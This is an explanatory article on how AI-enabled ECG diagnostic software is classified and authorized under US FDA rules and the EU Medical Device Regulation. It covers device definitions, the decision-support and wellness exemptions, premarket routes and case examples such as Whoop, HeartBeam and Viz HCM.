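# How AI-enabled ECG and other diagnostic software gets regulatory approval in the United States and the European Union

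## What AI-enabled ECG software does and what regulators ask of it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap, painless and among the most common tests in medicine, and computers have been used for decades to produce a first reading. Older programs follow rules that engineers and cardiologists wrote. AI-enabled ECG software uses machine learning instead. Its developer trains a model on a large archive of past recordings, and the model detects similar patterns in new ones.

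Most such software counts as a medical device in the United States and the European Union, so its maker must take it through premarket review before anyone may sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts this review in the US. In the EU, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated to assess devices. Both start from the maker's claim about what the software detects, in which patients and under what conditions. The FDA calls the official statement of this claim the "indications for use".

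### From the heartbeat to the output

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse in the heart's upper chambers (the atria). The impulse pauses briefly, then spreads through the lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump the blood out. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* explains that the P wave on an ECG trace marks the activation of the atria, the QRS complex the activation of the ventricles, and the T wave the ventricles' electrical recovery. In the standard test, according to the medical reference work StatPearls (2026), ten wires connect the machine to the patient's limbs and chest, and it records for ten seconds while the patient lies still.

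A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to record twelve "leads", each a voltage difference that shows the heart's activity from one direction. Lead I, for example, compares the left arm with the right arm, while the chest lead V1 compares one chest electrode with the average of three limb electrodes, according to *Improved delineation model of a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram*. Software receives the recording as twelve columns of voltages. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, give 200 or 250 samples a second as the usual rate for machine learning. At 250 samples a second, a ten-second ECG contains 30,000 numbers across the twelve leads.

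Those numbers need cleaning first. Breathing makes the baseline drift, muscles add noise, and mains electricity adds interference at 50 or 60 cycles a second. Filters remove most of this. Uncorrected drift can be mistaken for a shift in the ST segment, the stretch after the QRS complex where doctors look for signs of a heart attack. The software also converts recordings from different machines to the same sampling rate and lead order. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn that without this standardization, a model's performance can collapse at a hospital with different ECG equipment.

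A rule-based program then measures intervals and wave heights and compares them with written criteria. For example, it reports first-degree heart block if more than 200 milliseconds pass between the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex. A neural network works directly from the voltages. During training it processes many thousands of ECGs, each with a label such as "atrial fibrillation", and an algorithm adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels well. For a new ECG it returns a score, often a probability. The maker sets a threshold, and the software reports a finding when the score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold detects more people who have the condition but also produces more false alarms.

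### Three kinds of product

Interpretation software identifies rhythms and waveform abnormalities that a cardiologist could also see, so anyone with the training can check the output against the trace and disagree with it. Atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm of the atria, appears on an ECG as irregularly spaced QRS complexes without distinct P waves. AliveCor's Corvair Monza, which the FDA cleared in 2026, produces a first reading of a resting 12-lead ECG for a clinician to review. Other products analyze recordings from a Holter monitor, a portable device that a patient wears for a day or more. Innolitics' *Cardiology AI* (2026), an analysis of FDA data, treats this group as a continuation of decades-old software with a new algorithm.

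That check fails for software that infers a disease doctors do not normally diagnose from an ECG. A common target is low ejection fraction, in which the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Developers therefore collect data from patients who had both tests and train the model to predict the scan result from the ECG. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach. The company Anumana has US clearances for detecting low ejection fraction and pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Viz.ai has authorization for software that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Tempus AI's ECG-AF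 estimates the probability of atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm, atrial flutter, within the next twelve months.

The FDA uses the device type "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software", or notification software for short, for products that flag a likely condition for follow-up but do not diagnose it. Its formal classification appeared in the Federal Register in September 2026, according to FDA's *CDRH New* (2026). A cardiologist who doubts a flag gains little by looking at the ECG again, since the pattern may be invisible to the eye. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* also describes many of these models as "black boxes", with no transparent explanation of what drove the output. The practical way to check a flag is to run another test, usually an echocardiogram.

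Consumer watch features give the first reading to the wearer. Some record an ECG from a single lead. Others record no ECG and instead use an optical sensor to track the pulse at the wrist and software to check it for irregularity. Apple got FDA authorization for one feature of each type in 2018, and Samsung and Withings later released their own. According to Innolitics, every over-the-counter label states that the feature does not provide a diagnosis. StatPearls notes that watches may be less accurate than a 12-lead ECG and that an abnormal result needs confirmation by standard clinical testing.

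### How a wrong answer harms a patient

None of this software touches anyone. Its risks run through the decisions that people make on the strength of its output.

A false negative is a missed case. If interpretation software overlooks a heart attack and a busy clinician accepts the reading, treatment starts late. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite a 2022 study in which conventional automatic interpretation misread 26.5% of ECGs in an assessment of ST-elevation heart attacks, the type in which speed matters most. With notification software the harm is less direct. The patient came in for another reason, and nobody would have looked for a weak heart muscle without the software, so a missed case leaves the patient no worse off unless the doctor takes the lack of an alert as reassurance and cancels a scan that symptoms would have justified. Missing the condition still matters because it is common,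 treatable and often undiagnosed, as *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out. A watch wearer with chest symptoms may stay at home after a normal result.

False positives are alarms in people without the disease. They cause anxiety, repeat testing and cost, and take up clinicians' time. They can also lead to unnecessary treatment. For example, a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation may put a patient on a blood thinner, which raises the risk of bleeding. A false positive usually does less harm than a missed heart attack, but software that screens every routine ECG in a hospital system can produce many false positives.

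Four measures describe how often these errors occur.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag.
- **Prevalence** is the share of the tested group who have the condition.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

The first three determine the fourth:

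PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the proportion of all tested people who are true positives, and the denominator adds the proportion who are false positives. As a condition gets rarer, false positives increase relative to true positives, so PPV falls even though the software has not changed. A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know the PPV, but makers more often highlight sensitivity and specificity. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, a study of 13,960 US patients, software for detecting low ejection fraction had 84.5% sensitivity and 83.6% specificity. Prevalence was 7.9%, and only 30.5% of flagged patients had the condition.

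All four figures also depend on the reference standard, the method used to determine who has the disease. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a Mayo Clinic study in which some patients had a positive ECG screen but no low ejection fraction on their echocardiogram. These patients would usually be counted as false positives, but they were about four times as likely as patients with a negative screen to develop a low ejection fraction later, which suggests that the model had detected early disease in some of them.

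### The legal standard in the two systems

US law requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control is needed to provide that assurance. According to the copy of the federal classification rules at Lexaris, class I devices need only general controls, which are basic duties such as registration, record-keeping and truthful labelling. Class II adds special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device, such as particular clinical tests or label warnings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a device belongs in class III when neither set of controls is known to suffice and the device sustains life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

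Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness is less than certainty. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA weighs the probable benefit to health against probable injury or illness, considers the device's reliability, and relies only on "valid scientific evidence". By the regulation's definitions, a device is safe when its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks under the conditions on its label, and effective when its use will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population. Congress also requires the FDA to consider the "least burdensome" appropriate means of evaluation when it specifies the clinical data a maker needs to show effectiveness, according to the U.S. Code (2010).

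This legal "effectiveness" differs from what most people mean by "efficacy". In medical research, efficacy usually means that a treatment works under the controlled conditions of a trial, and effectiveness that it works in ordinary care. In everyday speech, efficacy means that patients get better. For diagnostic software, the clinically significant result is normally that the product identifies the condition, in the patients its label covers, often enough to be useful. A maker can usually show this with an accuracy study and need not prove that patients live longer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) shows how few have tried to.

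The EU system differs from the American one mainly in who makes the decision. Under the Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745 (MDR), the maker declares that its device conforms to the regulation and puts the CE mark on it, and no central agency authorizes devices of this kind. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker may do so only after a notified body has assessed the device's documentation or the maker's quality system, often both, and issued a certificate. Annex I of the MDR sets a standard similar to the American one, requiring that a device achieve the performance its maker intends, that it be safe and effective, and that its risks be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient.

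### Cleared, granted, approved, CE marked

News reports and company websites often call any device that has passed FDA review "FDA-approved". In its announcements, the FDA distinguishes between "510(k) clearance", a "granted De Novo request" and "premarket approval". Each term refers to a different review route and a different finding.

| Term | Who decides | What the decision means |
|---|---|---|
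| Cleared (510(k)) | FDA | The device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the US market |
| Granted (De Novo) | FDA | The device is a new type of low or moderate risk, and general or special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness; later makers can cite it as a predicate |
| Approved (premarket approval, PMA) | FDA | The maker's own evidence gives reasonable assurance for a high-risk, class III device |
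| CE marked | The maker, usually with a notified body's certificate | The maker declares that the device meets the EU's requirements |

A clearance means the FDA found the new device substantially equivalent to an older one, its predicate. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the new device goes into the same class as its predicate and must meet the same requirements. The assurance of safety and effectiveness therefore rests partly on the older product. For devices in general, this route does not usually require clinical data on safety and effectiveness (Congressional Research Service, 2013). "Authorized" covers all three American outcomes. A CE mark by itself is weaker evidence, since toys and electrical goods carry it too. On a medical device, a four-digit number beside the mark shows that a notified body took part in the assessment.

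Few of the AI-enabled medical devices loosely called "FDA-approved" have received premarket approval. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,553 clearances, 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals.

### How many devices there are

Those figures come from the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, which held 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026. The latest decision on the list dates from June 29, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko classes 154 of the entries as cardiovascular, about 9.5%, and 1,230 as radiology. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) found that cardiovascular authorizations rose from 36 in 2016–2019 to 62 in 2023–2025, while their share of all AI-enabled authorizations fell from 18.9% to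 7.8%.

The total is incomplete and can count a product more than once. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that hosts the list, explains that the list is not comprehensive and that staff find entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. A new version of a product adds another entry if it received its own authorization. The cardiovascular category includes heart ultrasound, blood-pressure prediction and equipment with built-in AI as well as ECG software. Innolitics looked only at standalone cardiovascular software and found 97 devices up to March 2026, of which 48 apply machine learning to ECG waveforms.

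## Deciding whether the software is a medical device

A developer first has to settle what the software is for. US law defines a device by its intended use. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains that the definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. To establish intent, the FDA can look at the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The EU definition of "intended purpose" is narrower. It rests on the maker's own label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025).

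The United States and the European Union both apply the medical device test to each software function separately, so an app can contain one function that is a device and several that are not.

### The US exemption for decision support

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed five categories of software from the US device definition. One is clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide about a patient's care. Only some of it qualifies. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which a function must meet:

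1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as ECG electrodes and their electronics.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
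4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that analyzes an ECG waveform fails the first criterion because it analyzes a pattern. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, and it counts both the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as patterns. Software that measures QRS complexes, or uses them to detect heart rate, arrhythmias or structural abnormalities, therefore also fails, even if another company's cleared machine produced the recording.

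Software that presents its output as a suggestion can still be a medical device. In one of the FDA's examples, software takes five successive intervals between heartbeats from a Holter recording, identifies a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing. The FDA classes this as a device function, just like software that diagnoses atrial fibrillation from the same data.

Software that works from a clinician's reading of the ECG trace may not be a device. A clinician's note that an ECG shows signs of atrial fibrillation is medical information under the second criterion. Software that takes this diagnosis from a Holter report and ranks the treatment options meets the third criterion, and it is not regulated as a device if the clinician can also check the basis for the ranking. Software for urgent decisions is still a device. For example, software that combines ST-segment changes from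 an ECG report with blood test results to identify possible heart attacks fails the third and fourth criteria, because it gives a specific diagnostic output for a decision that cannot wait.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its decision-support and general-wellness guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the decision-support document on January 29. Critics of the 2022 decision-support guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the statute did not contain (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the agency made changes this large without seeking public comment.

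The four criteria are statutory, so the FDA could change only its interpretation of them. FDA staff explained the changes at a town hall in March, which is recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The most useful change for developers concerns software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options. This software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. The policy can cover a score for future cardiovascular risk based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. In the FDA's example, it does not cover a score for risk in the next 24 hours because the clinician would not have time to consider the basis for the score, though an official added that not every 24-hour prediction would necessarily fail.

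The FDA also clarified that isolated measurements, such as routine vital signs taken at an appointment, generally do not form a pattern. These clarifications do not change the status of waveform analysis software, which still fails the first criterion.

The Cures Act excludes software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to disease. Under its broader wellness policy, the FDA does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products, including hardware, are devices. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the revised policy expressly covers wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability.

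To fall under the FDA's general wellness policy, a product must be non-invasive, and its maker must not offer it as a substitute for an authorized device or as a guide to medical care. Numbers that look like clinical values need validation. The product may tell users that seeing a professional could help, provided it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The FDA lists "electrocardiogram recording and analysis devices" among the products outside the policy. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that the revision introduces ambiguities that may be hard to handle in practice.

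The FDA has not reviewed these products, and it states that coverage by the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. Hospital buyers therefore cannot treat this leniency as an endorsement.

### The EU test

The MDR's definition of a medical device includes software that its maker intends for "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". It therefore covers a model that estimates the risk of future atrial fibrillation as clearly as one that detects existing atrial fibrillation.

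The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, turns the definition into decision steps in its guidance MDCG 2019-11. It revised the document in June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found several clarifications, including on AI, but no substantive changes. The guidance is not legally binding. Its steps are:

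1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that process input data and create output data? If not, this guidance does not apply.
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, does it drive or influence a hardware device, or is it one of the non-medical products that the MDR also regulates? If so, the regulation covers it on that basis.
3. Does it do more than store, archive, transmit or simply search data? If not, it is not a device.
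4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? Software that only aggregates population data does not.
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own under the definition? If so, it is medical device software.

The EU has no counterpart to the American decision-support exemption. The Medical Device Coordination Group treats software as a device if it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, even when a clinician could check the reasoning. A program that ranks treatments for atrial fibrillation could be exempt in the US but need a CE mark in the EU. The group also holds that the risk of harm has no bearing on whether software is a device, though it matters when the maker works out the device's class.

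### Four products under both tests

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm that flags weak heart muscle from an ECG | Device | Device |
| Viewer that only stores and displays traces | Not a device | Not a device |
| Watch that shows heart rate for fitness | Wellness product; no premarket review | Not a device |
| General chatbot shown a photo of an ECG | Unsettled, unless the maker offers it for reading ECGs | Unsettled, unless the maker offers it for reading ECGs |

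**The algorithm** is clearly a medical device in both the US and the EU. It analyzes a waveform to find a sign of disease, so it fails the first US criterion for exemption. It passes steps three to five of the EU test because it interprets data, does so for an individual patient, and has a diagnostic purpose. Calling its output a notification doesn't change either result.

**The viewer** is not a device in the US because the Cures Act also excludes software that stores, transfers or displays device data without interpreting it. In the EU, it is excluded at step three. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives the similar example of a system that ambulance crews use to store ECGs and send them to a distant doctor. Adding automatic interval measurements would make the viewer a device in the US, and adding arrhythmia alerts would make it one in both systems. A display filter is harder to classify.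 In the EU, changing how data look can count as a medical function if it serves a medical purpose, so a filter that helps a doctor assess the ST segment probably counts, while a change made only for file compatibility does not.

Whether **the watch** is a medical device depends on its maker's claims. The FDA treats heart-rate monitoring during recreation as a wellness use, and the EU guidance excludes fitness apps. An app that alerts the wearer to irregular heartbeats in order to detect arrhythmia is a device in the EU, and the FDA's wellness policy does not cover it. The FDA now allows a wellness product to give a vague prompt to see a doctor, within limits. The EU guidance does not explicitly permit this, so a maker cannot assume that the same prompt is acceptable there.

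**The chatbot** is the hardest to classify. If it analyzes a photo for a medical purpose, it fails the first US exemption criterion, because the FDA treats any picture analyzed that way as a medical image. If it advises patients, it also fails the third, which covers only recommendations to health professionals. But a product that fails the exemption is a device only if it also meets the basic definition, and the maker of a general assistant can argue that it never intended the product for diagnosis.

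A maker's argument that its software isn't intended to read ECGs is stronger in the EU, where intended purpose is based on the maker's own materials. In the US, the FDA can also consider the software's design, so training it specifically on labelled ECGs might count against the maker. Software advertised for reading ECGs would be a medical device in both systems.

Officials have said little about chatbots. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes the January revisions as addressing AI chatbots, but neither document works through a case like this one. At the March town hall, an FDA official said only that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The official did not say when a general-purpose product becomes a device.

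### Software a hospital builds for its own patients

A hospital with a large ECG archive can train its own model. If the model analyzes waveforms for patient care, it performs a device function no matter who developed it. How much of the law the hospital must follow varies.

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a health institution in the EU makes and uses in-house from most of the regulation, including the need for a CE mark. The relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I still apply, and the institution must meet these conditions:

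- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity or manufacture it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market can meet the needs of its patient group, or can do so at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the device's design, manufacture, performance and intended purpose in enough detail for the authorities to check compliance, and makes the device accordingly.
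- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any Annex I requirement that the device does not fully meet.
- It reviews experience from clinical use, corrects problems, and gives the authorities information on request.

A hospital cannot give its model to a separately owned hospital, even for free. The condition on equivalent devices may also become harder to satisfy as more products reach the market, because a hospital that builds its own detector of low ejection fraction has to explain why a CE-marked one would not be suitable.

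US law has no matching provision for hospitals. Federal rules exempt licensed practitioners from registration, and therefore from the 510(k) requirement, when they make devices solely for use in their own practice. The FDA's policy on device software functions applies the same idea to apps. A doctor may write an app for their own patients and share it within a group practice, but becomes a manufacturer by promoting it to doctors elsewhere. It is unclear whether a health system that runs one model across a dozen hospitals counts as a "practice". The FDA could address this in a new draft of the policy, which is among the top priorities in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

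### A warning letter over a "wellness" feature

Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, introduced a feature called Blood Pressure Insights without FDA authorization. After calibration with an ordinary cuff, it estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep. Whoop considered it a wellness feature, but the FDA disagreed and sent the company a *Warning Letter* (2025) on July 14.

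In the letter, which SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reprints, the FDA reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of what the maker says. It cited Whoop's advertising of "medical-grade" insights and a gauge that used colors to indicate a target range. Whoop's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA also rejected the idea that the feature was low risk, since a falsely low reading could delay treatment and contribute to a stroke. By the same reasoning, a chatbot maker could not safely rely on a notice saying "not medical advice".

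Whoop refused to disable the feature (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, August 2025). *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive. One weakness of the "inherent association" argument is that doctors also use heart rate in diagnosis, yet the FDA accepts heart-rate monitoring as a wellness function.

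The January 2026 guidance then changed the policy. One of its examples of an acceptable wellness product is a wrist-worn device that reports blood pressure, provided the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. The FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cited both the new policy and Whoop's changes to the product and its labeling, and limited the decision to the modified version, so the outcome does not settle whether the FDA or Whoop was right in 2025.

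Whoop's ECG feature went through the usual FDA review and, according to the company, already had clearance. The new wellness policy would not have exempted it from that review. A developer who is unsure about a product can ask the FDA before launch, either for a device determination through a 513(g) request or for feedback through a Q-Submission.

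## Finding the device class and the route to the US market

A maker whose software counts as a device next has to find the device's class. In the United States, any device that was not on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress passed the law behind the present system, automatically starts in class III, the strictest class, and needs premarket approval. Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an FDA order on software that measures ejection fraction from heart images, explains that this happens regardless of the device's risk, and that the device stays in class III until the FDA acts to move it.

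Almost all diagnostic software leaves class III through a 510(k) or a De Novo request. In the second quarter of 2026, the FDA authorized 86 AI devices, 84 through 510(k), two through De Novo and none through PMA, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

### What the applicant must prove

In a **510(k)**, the applicant shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. The submission contains a side-by-side description of the two devices, software test results and, if the differences between the devices require it, a clinical study.

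A **De Novo** applicant has nothing to compare with, so it must show directly that general or special controls are enough to manage its device's risks. Much of the work consists of listing the ways the device could cause harm and matching each to a measure that limits it. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* names four such risks for software that looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy on an ECG:

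- a false result leads to wrong treatment or diagnosis;
- the model is biased, or works poorly in the patients it is meant for;
- someone uses it on unsupported patients or with unsupported equipment;
- clinicians rely too heavily on its output when they decide on follow-up.

The measures against these risks became the special controls for the whole device type. Most alerts would be false because the disease is rare. The FDA accepted this because follow-up tests carry little risk and the software can find patients who have no symptoms.

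Until 2012, a company had to submit a 510(k) and receive an order placing its device in class III before it could make a De Novo request. It can now apply directly if it determines that no predicate exists. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions, advises companies in *De Novo Requests for Diagnostic Devices* to discuss the choice between a 510(k) and a De Novo with the FDA early. The agency usually wants more extensive testing for a De Novo, but it has sometimes steered Innolitics clients who expected to need one toward a 510(k).

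**PMA** is for devices that remain in class III. The applicant must submit evidence about its own device, normally including clinical studies, and describe how it makes the device. Approval covers only that device, so a competitor cannot cite it as a predicate and must submit its own evidence.

### How the claim decides the route

A device's class and route to the US market depend more on its indications for use than on its algorithm. Suppose a company has trained one neural network on 12-lead ECGs and can choose what to claim for it.

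- The network identifies atrial fibrillation in a recording, for a clinician to confirm. Interpretation software has done this for decades, so the company can find a predicate and submit a 510(k).
- It finds signs of low ejection fraction and suggests an echocardiogram. This is notification software, and a 510(k) is again available.
- A negative result means that the doctor can skip the echocardiogram. The claim does not fit the notification category, whose makers must warn users not to rule out follow-up because the software found nothing. The company would probably need a De Novo, with strong evidence on missed cases.
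- The network works inside a defibrillator and decides whether the patient needs a shock. Automated external defibrillators do this, and they are class III devices that require PMA.

The indications also limit which patients the software can be marketed for. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) reports the clearance of Tempus AI's software for pulmonary hypertension. The software is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness or chest pain and no known history of the disease. Tempus AI has to supply evidence only for those patients, but it may not promote the software for screening healthy adults.

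### Substantial equivalence, step by step

The FDA's 2014 guidance on the 510(k) program sets out the comparison as a sequence of decisions. For most of these decisions, a single failure makes the device "not substantially equivalent", and it stays in class III.

1. **Is there a valid predicate?** It must be legally on the market and must not itself require PMA.
2. **Do the two devices have the same intended use?** Intended use here means the general purpose. The indications, which name the disease and the patients, may differ as long as the difference does not create a new purpose.
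3. **Do they have the same technological characteristics?** For software, these include the input signal, the algorithm and the output. If they are the same, the devices are substantially equivalent.
4. **If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?** A neural network that replaces written rules for detecting atrial fibrillation raises the same question as before: how often is it wrong? Software that also adjusted a patient's drug dose would raise a question that never applied to the predicate.
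5. **Do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?** The FDA checks first that the test methods are acceptable, then looks at the results.

An applicant may cite more than one predicate but may not take the intended use from one device and the technology from another, because then neither comparison would cover the whole product.

Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature, which the FDA cleared on September 11, 2025, shows how much a device can differ from its predicate and still pass the test. The feature uses the Apple Watch's optical pulse sensor to look for patterns that suggest high blood pressure. It runs in the background at home, alerts the wearer, and needs no prescription. Apple's chosen predicate, Viz HCM, looks for a different disease in a different signal, the 12-lead ECG. It works on demand in a hospital, where a clinician reads the result.

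In the summary that the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, Apple argued that the two products nevertheless have the same intended use. Each takes a non-invasive measurement, checks for one cardiovascular condition and suggests further testing without giving a diagnosis. At the fourth step, Apple argued that the differences "do not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness" and that the special controls for notification software were enough to evaluate them. For the fifth step, it supplied its own clinical results.

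### HeartBeam's refusal and appeal

HeartBeam makes a credit-card-sized device that records the heart's signals without cables. The FDA cleared that hardware in December 2024. The company then wanted to add software that converts the recording into a synthesized 12-lead ECG, a trace that looks like the standard one but is made without the usual ten electrodes.

HeartBeam submitted its ECG software to the FDA in January 2025. In late November, the FDA found the software not substantially equivalent to its predicate (Fierce Biotech, *HeartBeam swells on turning FDA rejection into ECG clearance*). A company in this position can submit a new 510(k) with more data, request De Novo classification, apply for PMA or appeal. HeartBeam told investors that its clinical study had met its pre-agreed endpoints and that labeling changes could resolve any remaining concerns.

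HeartBeam appealed, and the FDA reversed the decision in just over two weeks, though the official timeline allows 60 days. HeartBeam announced that the clearance was for assessing arrhythmias at home. This is narrower than the use of a standard 12-lead ECG, which doctors also use to look for heart attacks.

The FDA does not normally publish refusal letters, so this account comes largely from the company. If HeartBeam was right that labeling could settle the matter, the dispute was probably more about what users would think the synthesized trace could be used for than about how accurately the software produced it. The case also shows that meeting a study's endpoints does not guarantee clearance, because reviewers must also accept that the study supports the claim on the label.

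### The categories for ECG software

To find a predicate, a maker looks for the regulation that describes its type of product. Five categories in Part 870 of the federal device rules, all class II, cover most ECG software. eCFR's *Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) contains the older categories.

| Category | Regulation | What the product does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable diagnostic computer | 21 CFR 870.1425 | Calculates measurements from electrodes or other sensors | Software that measures ECG intervals |
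| Electrocardiograph | 21 CFR 870.2340 | Processes signals from electrodes and displays the heart's electrical activity | A 12-lead ECG machine and its software |
| Arrhythmia detector and alarm | 21 CFR 870.1025 | Monitors an ECG and signals when an arrhythmia occurs | A hospital monitor with rhythm alarms |
| ECG software for over-the-counter use | 21 CFR 870.2345 | Creates, analyzes and displays an ECG for a consumer; can help identify arrhythmias but gives no diagnosis | Apple's ECG app |
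| Notification software | 21 CFR 870.2380 | Suggests the likelihood of one cardiovascular condition, for follow-up | Viz HCM |

One product may measure intervals, display the trace and detect arrhythmias, so its clearance can refer to several of the older categories. The FDA sorts products more finely with three-letter product codes. It typically clears AI software that interprets 12-lead or Holter recordings under the codes DPS and MHX, according to Innolitics. DPS belongs to the electrocardiograph regulation and MHX to the one for arrhythmia detectors, so a neural network falls into the same category as the rule-based program it replaces.

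The two newer categories began with De Novo grants and have more specific definitions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use* (2024) requires clinical testing of both the recording's quality and the detection algorithm's accuracy. Watch features that use an optical pulse sensor to check for irregular rhythms have their own regulation, 21 CFR 870.2790. Apple's hypertension feature uses the same kind of sensor, but its claim is different, so it was classified as notification software.

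### How the notification category grew

Viz.ai submitted its De Novo request for Viz HCM on January 10, 2023, and the FDA granted it on August 3. The grant created the notification category, which the FDA limits to software that "identifies a single condition" from non-invasive measurements made during routine care. The category excludes software for detecting arrhythmias.

Competitors followed within weeks. RegDataLab's *QXX* dates the clearance of CorVista Health's system for coronary artery disease to September 8, 2023. Anumana submitted its first algorithm for low ejection fraction on September 5 and received clearance by September 28, according to the 510k Database. It must have developed and tested the software before the category existed, and the Viz HCM grant then gave it a predicate.

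Low ejection fraction then became the most common claim. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows a clearance for Eko Health in March 2024, and RegDataLab's *QYE* lists clearances in 2025 for Tempus AI, Bunkerhill Health and another Anumana algorithm. Clearances for other conditions came later. Anumana received clearance for pulmonary hypertension on March 28, 2026 (510k Database's *K252360 ECG-AI Pulmonary Hypertension (PH) 12-Lead algorithm (1020)*) and for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, on April 7, according to the FDA. In spring 2026, Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* listed 12 devices under seven product codes.

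The FDA's *Product Classification* database gives the codes definitions that differ only in the disease named. The code for coronary artery disease covers software that suggests "the likelihood of coronary artery disease for further referral or diagnostic follow-up". The same wording is used for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and for leaking heart valves. Each entry lists class II, a 510(k) submission and regulation 870.2380.

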